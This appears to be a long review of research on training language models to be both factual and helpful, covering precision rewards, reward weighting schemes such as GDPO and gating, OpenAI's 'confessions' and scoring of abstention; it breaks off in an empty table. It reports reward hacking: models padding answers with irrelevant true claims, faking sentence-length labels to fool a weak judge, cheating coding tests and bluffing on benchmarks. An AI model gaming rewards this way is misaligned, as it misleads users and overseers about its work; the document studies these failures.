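A reply with a single safe claim would rank highest on plain precision, but it ranks last when 1 is added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues describe the 1 as a guard against dividing by zero. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that it also favours the longer of two replies with equal precision. This effect shrinks as replies get longer. At 90% precision, a reply with 10 claims scores 0.82 and one with 100 claims scores 0.89.

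The logarithmic term rewards detail more explicitly. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it adds about 0.03 to the reply with 20 supported claims and 0.04 to the one with 45. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it adds 0.30 and 0.38, which is large compared with a relevance bonus of 0.1.

For relevance, Chen and colleagues used the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the judge. It generates an answer to the question and then judges whether the policy's answer is better. This takes little compute and directly checks whether training is making the model less helpful than it was. But the relevance judgments then depend on a fairly weak model.

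### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different versions of the reward and tested each resulting model on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Win rate |
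|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

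Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the model won only 43.5 per cent of comparisons. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues read the replies and found them padded with true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

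When the relevance reward replaced the detail reward, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate increased to 54.4 per cent. Compared with rewarding precision alone, the gain in precision was 1.6 points smaller, but the win rate was nearly 11 points higher. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the detail term in their formula has a weight of zero in their headline result. When they gave detail a heavy weight, the model produced 88 per cent more supported claims than at the start, but its answers were padded again.

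A comparison with DPO suggests that the relevance reward accounted for most of the gain in win rate. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs ranked by precision. It reached nearly the same precision (67.8 per cent) but won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons. Scoring fresh replies on precision raised the win rate to 43.5 per cent, and adding the relevance reward raised it to 54.4 per cent.

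In one example, the starting model answered a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York by describing its emergency department as among the busiest and giving an invented number of annual visits. The trained model's answer kept the description but left out the number.

Two of the six test sets pull up the 54.4 per cent average. The model won 65.2 per cent on one of them and 59.8 per cent on biographies, but between 47.1 and 52.8 per cent on the other four, roughly level with the starting model. It's a little odd that a model with half as many unsupported claims did no better than that on those four. Either accuracy had little effect on GPT-4o's judgements, or the replies got worse in some other way that affected them. No people rated the answers, because Chen and colleagues considered human fact-checking too expensive.

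### Other ways to pair the two rewards

Ma and colleagues, at Tencent, kept a preference model and added a second model that judges whether each sentence is correct. They wanted the second model to tell whether a sentence is true, not just whether a document supports it. In their example, a document that says *1984* came out in 1949 seems to support the answer that George Orwell wrote it in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. Annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences from answers to search queries, first for agreement with the documents and then for truth, and explained how they got from the first judgment to the second. The correctness model learned to follow the same steps.

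During policy training, the reward for each sentence is its own correctness score plus a weighted preference score for the whole answer. A false sentence therefore receives a lower reward without reducing the rewards for the true sentences around it.

Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu built a checklist of facts for each question before training (*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They sampled eight answers from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important ones that had support, about 11 per question. A reply earns reward for covering the checklist and loses reward for contradicting it. A small truthfulness model also scores all the reply's claims without searching, and a preference reward is added with a weight of 0.1. Computing the factual rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

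The checklist discourages some padding, because a list about Leon Wildes would not include facts about immigration law. But the checklist contains only facts the starting model could already produce, so it cannot reward the model for learning anything new.

The third design comes from customer support. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) at the technology company T-Tech trained an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme. They had thousands of replies from human operators, but operators can see records that the agent cannot. The agent's own sources fully supported 74.8 per cent of 8,680 factual claims in those replies. The agent is rewarded only for covering these supported claims.

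Stoianov and colleagues multiply precision $p$ by a factor that depends on coverage $c$, so the core of the reward is $p(0.3 + 0.7c)$. Suppose one reply has a precision of 0.9 and covers half the verified claims, while another has a precision of 0.5 and covers all of them. The formula gives the first reply 0.585 and the second 0.5. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which Stoianov and colleagues had tried first, would give 0.643 and 0.667, ranking the second reply higher even though half its claims lack support. With the rest of the reward unchanged, switching to the new formula cut the share of answers flagged for hallucinations from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent, and the agent addressed customers' needs slightly more often.

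All three teams also trained with one side of the reward missing. Their measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within each system:

| System | Reward | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Preference only | 56% of answers fully correct | 36% preferred to the starting model's |
| | Correctness only | 53% | 35% |
| | Both | 63% | 46% |
| Li and colleagues | Checklist, no truthfulness model | 42% precision | 95% win rate |
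| | Truthfulness model, no checklist | 72% | 37% |
| | Both | 55% | 95% |
| Stoianov and colleagues | Coverage only | 23% of answers not flagged | 87% of responses met the customer's need |
| | Precision only | 75% | 62% |
| | Both (harmonic mean) | 68% | 68% |

In the Baidu and T-Tech systems, rewarding one aim alone hurt the other. Li and colleagues kept the preference reward at 0.1 in every version, but the win rate still fell to 37 per cent when the truthfulness model dominated, so a small reward for helpfulness is evidently not enough. Their 95 per cent win rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the opponent was a model with no training as an assistant, prompted with ten examples. On a harder set of questions, adding the truthfulness model did reduce helpfulness, lowering the win rate from 81.5 to 65.5 per cent.

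The Tencent result is more encouraging but rests on only 94 questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The starting model already got 51 per cent of the answers fully right, so the correctness reward alone added only two answers. On another 100 questions from a public dataset, fully correct answers rose from 66 to 76 with the preference reward alone, 84 with the correctness reward alone and 86 with both. The correctness model is not very good at spotting wrong sentences. Its F1 score, which combines how many wrong sentences it catches with how often the sentences it flags are in fact wrong, is about 0.34 out of 1. Ma and colleagues make a reasonable case that even a weak signal about truth can help when combined with a preference model, but a difference of two answers could easily be chance.

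T-Tech then tested its agent on real customers. The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3 per cent with the old scripted bot to 80.8 per cent with the new agent, over about 17,500 conversations each. Fewer customers contacted support again within 48 hours, which suggests that they were not giving up. The new system also had a better knowledge base, among other changes, so the reward explains only part of the improvement.

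A judge's preference did not match the results with real customers in a smaller trial that Stoianov and colleagues ran beforehand. They compared the final version with one trained to resemble good operator replies. The judge preferred the latter's answers 74.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. With customers, however, the version the judge preferred closed 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4 per cent for the final version. It also hallucinated more, which may be why it did worse. Most claims in this literature about preserving helpfulness depend on a similar judge, including those of Chen and colleagues.

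### What happened when others rebuilt these methods

Pratuat Amatya, Vinay Setty and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Three were FLAME, the method of Chen and colleagues, and FactAlign, which learns from labels on whole replies and single sentences. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers and give some credit for declining to answer. The team first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

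| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in FActScore on biographies | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, gain in precision on biographies | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Chen and colleagues, gain in precision on general factual instructions | 19.5 points | 2.8 points |
| FAITH without its retrieval stage, average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

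When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, it again made the model more factual, though by a smaller margin, but they did not reproduce the claim that it does so without making the model less helpful. The rebuilt model won 37.7 per cent of comparisons, and correcting for length barely changed that. This is a serious test because they used the same 70-billion-parameter model and trained all of it. However, it is a single run, they had to replace reward models that Lin and colleagues never released, and they used a newer judge for the comparisons.

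Their other figures suggest that the separate factuality reward may not be the main cause of the loss, part of which appeared before that reward was introduced. Before any preference training, the model trained to imitate its own answers to factual questions won 19.3 per cent of comparisons against the standard system, while the one trained to imitate human answers throughout won 26.1 per cent.

FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general conversation data used in the original recipe, its score fell slightly. The benefit may therefore depend on that data as much as on the factual labels.

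KnowRL's result was reproduced, but it looks worse once declined questions are counted. The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent of the questions it answered, while the share it declined rose from 10 to 93 per cent. Of 500 questions, the earlier model answered 449 and got 9 right, while KnowRL answered 35 and got 2 right.

FAITH had the opposite problem. It never declined to answer, but after training on short answers it answered everything briefly, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On a later test, its biographies had the highest precision of all but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, an extreme case of achieving high precision by making a single safe claim.

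### True claims about the wrong thing

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the results on the same questions. No method produced a substantial improvement over the untrained model. Only two gains were significant. FAITH improved precision on its very short biographies, and the method of Chen and colleagues raised a combined measure of precision and coverage by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

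The model trained with Chen and colleagues' method fell from 41.6 to 23.1 per cent correct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most of the drop happened during the imitation stage, which left the model at 23.6 per cent before training with the reward began.

A more serious problem with the reward is that irrelevant claims can still increase it. In a first training run, which left out the relevance reward, one model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information, then described what garden designers do. The judge gave the reply zero for relevance, but its precision term was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the full reward, total reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

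The formula shows why. Suppose a model knows little about someone and writes 20 claims, of which 10 have support. The precision term is 10/21, or 0.48. If the model adds 20 true statements about gardening, the term rises to 30/41, or 0.73. Even if the longer reply loses the relevance bonus of 0.1, its score is still 0.16 higher. For a reply with 45 supported claims out of 50, the same padding adds only 0.03, which is less than the bonus it would lose. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on the subjects the model knows least about, where "I don't know" would serve the user better.

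There is less evidence that training made padding more common. In biographies, a relevance filter removed about 12 per cent of the untrained model's supported claims and 11 per cent of those from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. On general instructions, it removed 20 and 25 per cent. The other methods that produce long answers yielded irrelevant claims about as often. Models seem to pad their answers even without this reward, and the reward does not correct it.

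This part of the study is also a weak test of Chen and colleagues' method. Amatya and colleagues used it to train a model for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly changed, so the results can't show much about the reward's eventual effects, good or bad. The other methods on the common test also used small adapters on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with one run each, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

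The measuring tools add further doubt on both sides. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, a bigger change than any of the training had made. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's for 97 per cent of the claims it had marked as supported, but only 65 per cent of those it had marked as unsupported. A reward based on VeriScore will therefore penalise a fair number of claims that have evidence behind them.

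## How can two rewards be weighted so that neither is ignored?

When developers add two rewards together, the weights they choose don't fully determine how much each one affects training. In Chen and colleagues' factuality reward, for example, a relevance bonus of 0.1 was too small to offset what a model could gain by padding an answer on an obscure subject. A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies between replies to the same question and on how easily the policy can raise it.

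### What goes wrong in a weighted sum

GRPO turns rewards into a training signal, called the advantage, by comparing replies to the same prompt:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the total reward of reply $j$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of replies. Developers who use two rewards usually add them and apply this formula to the totals.

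When two rewards are added with equal weights, the one that varies more dominates. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that if the rewards are unrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 5 and correctness scores have a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlation is 0.98 for preference and 0.20 for correctness, and the policy learns almost entirely from preference.

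Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training Llama 3.2 3B on the sum of the two rewards raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by returning a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. An automated judge preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers rescaled each reward before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8 per cent of the time.

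Adding can also lose information when both rewards use the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two replies and two rewards, where each reward is either 0 or 1. The four replies about Earth's radius can illustrate the same point. Suppose that A (the right figure) earns both rewards, B (the vague answer) earns only the reward for support, C (the diameter) earns only the reward for helpfulness because the rater mistook it for the radius, and D (Jupiter) earns neither.

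Comparing D with B gives totals of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so B's advantage is 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71. Comparing D with A gives totals of 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so A's advantage is also 0.71. Training therefore encourages B, the vague reply, as strongly as A, which is both right and useful.

### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed changing the order of the steps. Their method, GDPO, applies the formula above to each reward separately and then adds the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger. MO-GRPO had used the same normalisation a few months earlier, but without this rescaling. Sparrow's developers also normalised rewards before adding them, but against running averages instead of other replies to the same prompt.

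The table shows what this does to three pairs of replies, before the rescaling across the batch:

| Replies compared | Helpfulness | Support | Totals | Advantages, GRPO | Advantages, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| D and A | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| C and B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

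GDPO correctly gives A twice the push that it gives B. But it gives no signal for choosing between C, a persuasive wrong answer, and B, a correct but useless one, because the two rewards disagree completely and cancel when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues give a three-reply example of such a conflict, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and write that GDPO would keep a non-zero signal. With equal weights this is wrong, because the normalised rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), add up to zero for every reply.

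Normalising within a group also discards the size of a difference. Suppose reply A scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 1 for support, while reply C scores 0.81 and 0. A plain sum favours A by 1.80 to 0.81. After normalisation, C's lead of 0.01 counts as much as A's lead of 1, so the two tie. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, but if all the replies are about equally helpful, normalisation still magnifies the preference model's noise.

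In experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO on summed rewards. On tool use, where a model has to call the right function in the right format, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO over five runs. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. This also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the model never learned the format.

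GDPO's experiments covered only tool use, mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) offer a comparison closer to dialogue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with three ways of combining rewards: adding them, multiplying them and normalising them as GDPO does.

| Measure | Sum | Product | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, correct format | 64.4% | 88.2% | 93.8% |
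| Tool use, accuracy (strict scoring) | 27.8% | 33.7% | 36.4% |
| General instructions, usefulness score | 3.03 | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| General instructions, harmlessness score | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.44 |

GDPO led clearly on tool use, but the methods performed almost equally well on helpfulness and safety. One likely reason is that reward models return scores with many decimal places, so totals rarely tie and GRPO loses less information. If so, normalisation would help only when one reward varied much more than the other. The result comes from a single small model, but it is a reason not to expect GDPO's gains on tool use to carry over to dialogue.

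### When one reward is easier than the other

Liu and colleagues found a different problem when they trained models on mathematics, rewarding them for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving competition problems. With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more fully under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

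One remedy is to give the easy reward a smaller weight. The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly began to trade brevity for something else only when the weight was 0.25.

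In GRPO, a reward's weight has no effect when that reward is the only one that varies between replies. If a model gets a question wrong in every reply, for example, the totals differ only by the length reward times its weight. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight, so 0.25 and 1 produce the same advantages. In dialogue, this would happen whenever a model knows nothing about a subject. All its replies would be wrong, and training would favour the most likeable one, however heavily the developers had weighted correctness. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so a smaller weight on likeability would reduce this effect, but correctness would still not counteract it because every reply would get the same correctness reward.

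The remedy that worked was a gate. Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only when the answer was correct. In general, a gate pays reward $k$ only when reward $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbb{1}(r_l \ge t)$$

The last factor equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column averages its accuracy over AIME and four other sets of problems.

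| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the model worse at AIME than before training. Only GDPO with the gate improved on the untrained model there, and it still cut the share of overlong answers from 86 to 12 per cent. The gate did little for GRPO, whose average accuracy stayed the same. AIME has only 30 problems, so GDPO's gain of 4.6 points from the gate amounts to less than two problems, but accuracy also rose on two of the other four sets. The weights also worked better with the gate. Lowering the length weight steadily increased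 the share of overlong answers, as expected.

Developers can't always tell in advance which reward will be the easy one. *SAW* (2026) describes a training run on a tool-use task, with equal weights, in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. Fixed weights can't adjust to such shifts, but the SAW method changes the weights as training proceeds.

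### Gates in a dialogue model

In dialogue, pleasing a rater is usually easier than being right, so the equivalent gate would pay for helpfulness only when a reply is correct. Applied to the Earth replies, it separates the pair that normalisation left tied:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Support | Sum | Product | Sum with helpfulness gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Right figure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
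| B. Vague answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C. Confident error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Jupiter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the rewards also stops C from outscoring B, but it gives B no credit for being correct. The gated sum ranks the replies in the order most developers would want.

Giving the helpfulness reward only to replies that pass a correctness check works only if the check is reliable. Suppose a reply makes 20 true claims and the checker wrongly rejects each one 5 per cent of the time. If every claim must pass, the reply gets its helpfulness reward only 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Replies with fewer claims would pass much more often, so the policy would learn to say less. Requiring 80 per cent of claims to pass would let the accurate reply through almost every time, but it would also give the full reward to some replies with four false claims. Real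 checkers may be worse than this, given how often human labellers disagreed with VeriScore about claims it had marked as unsupported.

A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from a question, because if no reply in the group is correct, none earns the helpfulness reward.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, compared gating with normalisation in a small agent that answers questions by searching. The reward had five parts, including whether the answer matched the known one, whether sources backed it and how much searching it took. Four attempts to normalise these parts separately all did worse than a gated sum, in which the other parts depended on correctness. Verma's explanation is that the parts are linked. More searching gives better-supported answers but lowers the reward for limiting searches, so the separate signals partly cancel. This fits the arithmetic above, but the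 evidence is thin. One of the four runs crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and the gated version also used an extra technique to keep training stable.

### Thresholds and constraints

A sum lets a high score on one reward offset a low score on another, even after normalisation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, raises this objection to GDPO. Safety is only one of five rewards in that setting, so an attempt that scores 8 for reaching its goal but breaks a safety rule could outrank a safe attempt that scores 5.

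Before GDPO, developers had dealt with this by letting one reward override the other. Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used only the safety score if the prompt was risky or the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. Helpfulness therefore could not make up for a very low safety score. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. On an ordinary prompt, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would get a reward of 0.14 if its safety score were 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score were 0.16. Above the threshold, making a reply safer did not increase its reward.

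Another approach is to treat correctness as a constraint. The developer sets a target, such as at most 5 per cent of claims being false, and trains for the most helpful policy that meets it. Developers commonly do this by subtracting a penalty for violations from the helpfulness reward. The penalty's weight rises while the policy misses the target and falls once the policy meets it. A target is easier to choose than a weight because it describes the outcome the developer wants. However, Liang and colleagues describe such methods as often unstable in practice, and the constraint does not reward reducing the share of false claims below 5 per cent.

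Meta's CGPO (Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, 2024) applied the constraint to each reply instead. Programs and language models judged replies against task-specific requirements, including factual accuracy. A reply that failed a check lost its preference reward, however high it was. This method is similar to the gate above and likewise depends on how good the judges are.

### A separate output for honesty

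OpenAI's work on "confessions", first published in December 2025, avoids having to choose a weight by applying the two rewards to different pieces of text. The model first answers the user, and training rewards that answer as usual. The model then writes a confession, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the answer's reward.

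Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this to work even with a reward model that can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If a false confession would also fool its judge 50 per cent of the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, since the model can point to where it cheated.

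OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate and were eventually correct in nearly all cases. In the example OpenAI published, the model confessed that the word counts were wrong despite the labels.

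Confessions disclose bad answers without improving them, and they address honesty more than correctness. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave a fault out of their confessions when they were confused than when they had misbehaved deliberately. A model that has learned a wrong value for Earth's radius, such as 12,742 kilometres, would not know of an error to confess. To correct such errors, developers would still need to reward the answer itself for correctness.

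### Blending at generation time

The methods so far fix the balance between rewards during training. Some researchers instead train a separate model, or part of a model, for each aim and combine them as the reply is being written. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Blending takes a weighted sum of these scores:

$$z = \sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the score from the part trained for aim $k$ and $w_k$ is that part's weight.

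Suppose the part trained for helpfulness gives "12,742" a score of 2.0 and "6,371" a score of 1.5, while the part trained for honesty gives "12,742" a 0.5 and "6,371" a 2.5. With equal weights, "6,371" wins by 2.0 to 1.25. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, "12,742" wins by 1.85 to 1.6. A bad weight can still lead to a wrong answer, but the developer can correct the weight without retraining the model.

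Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one shared model, Llama 3.1 8B, a separate output layer, or head, for each of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They trained each head with DPO on pairs of replies ranked for that aim alone. For comparison, they trained a single-head model on all the pairs together. Both the single-head model and an equally weighted blend of the three heads improved on the starting model, but the blend improved more.

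The difference was much larger when the researchers used only pairs on which helpfulness and honesty favoured different replies:

| Model | Helpfulness score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Single head, pooled pairs | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Honesty head | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Equal blend of heads | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Pooling contradictory preferences left the model much worse on both aims than before training. With separate heads, both scores rose. However, the helpfulness and honesty heads ended up surprisingly similar, perhaps because they share almost all of the network. Because trained reward models produced these scores, the increases do not show that the replies were more often true.

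Shen and colleagues also used reward models to choose each next step of a reply from several candidates. On mathematics problems, choosing steps for accuracy raised accuracy from 68.5 to 79.9 per cent, far more than training the heads did, but lowered the engagement score of the explanations from 0.51 to 0.46. Combining the trained heads with step-by-step choice gave an accuracy of 80.0 per cent and an engagement score of 0.86. These results suggest using a reliable check to select text as the model writes it, and training the model for vaguer aims.

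Liang and colleagues train one version of the policy for each reward, plus a "negative" version that imitates failures of every kind. They blend the logits of the reward-specific versions and subtract those of the negative one. All the versions share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. On general instructions, this method scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, ahead of the sum, the product and GDPO on both. On tool use, raising a version's weight improved the quality it was trained for, but correctness improved only slightly. With most of the weight on the correctness version, accuracy on one part of the test was 31.5 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent for GDPO.

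Blending also uses more computing resources for each reply. Shen and colleagues found that using two heads increased delay by about 13 per cent and memory use by about 7 per cent. The method of Liang and colleagues runs the whole network once for each version, so three rewards take about four times as much computation as a single policy.

### What developers disclose

Technical reports from 2026 show developers using simpler arrangements than most of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes scoring replies differently depending on the task. Programs check answers to logic and coding problems, and a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, a reward model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split for a StepFun model that handles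 images, with added penalties to discourage unsafe or unreliable open-ended replies.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also scores the prediction 25 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the reward, the team weights the ratings and the program's score 9 to 1, and it credits the program with limiting reward hacking.

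If those numbers are weights on the two scores, passing the program's check is worth 2.5 points. A prediction that fails the check could make up the difference with an average rating about 0.6 higher on the five-point scale. The check therefore determines which prediction scores higher only when their ratings are close.

Splitting rewards by task avoids the weighting problem because each prompt mainly gets one kind of reward. This suits a mathematics problem or a poem, but works less well for a question about someone's life or a medical condition, where the user needs an answer that is both true and useful and no program has the right answer to check against. The preference model scores the answers to these questions, so their accuracy depends on how many factual errors that model and any penalties can catch.

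## What should be rewarded when the model does not know the answer?

When a model does not know an answer, it can guess or admit that it doesn't know. A guess helps if it is right, which it may be, while an admission is never false but rarely helps much. The rewards developers assign to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions largely determine which the model learns to do.

### When a guess pays

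Suppose a right answer earns $a$, a wrong answer costs $b$ and abstaining earns $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $pa - (1-p)b$ on average. That is more than $c$ when

$$p > \frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. A model with no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

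Developers can raise the threshold by penalizing errors or rewarding abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining. KnowRL, one of the methods rebuilt in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns $3p-1$ on average by answering, which exceeds the 1 for abstaining only when $p$ is above two thirds. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is 1 for any reply that the retrieved evidence does not contradict, including "I don't know".

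| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test scoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| *Train for Truth* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% (never) |

Only the relative sizes matter. Doubling all three rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold where it was.

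### The argument that tests teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) persist. Their argument addresses the two stages of training separately.

The argument about pretraining rests on a proof by Kalai and colleagues. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or false, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model is also fairly likely to write any false statement it accepts. The proof shows that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its classification error rate, so a model that misclassifies 10 per cent of an even mix of valid and false statements should write falsehoods at least about 20 per cent of the time. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model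 classify them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from. Later training can break that assumption, and a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

The other part explains why models still bluff after later training. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so a model that bluffs beats an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. The test sets a confidence threshold of $t$ by deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent,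 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent.

A later version of the argument includes an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They then added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply these percentages:

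| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
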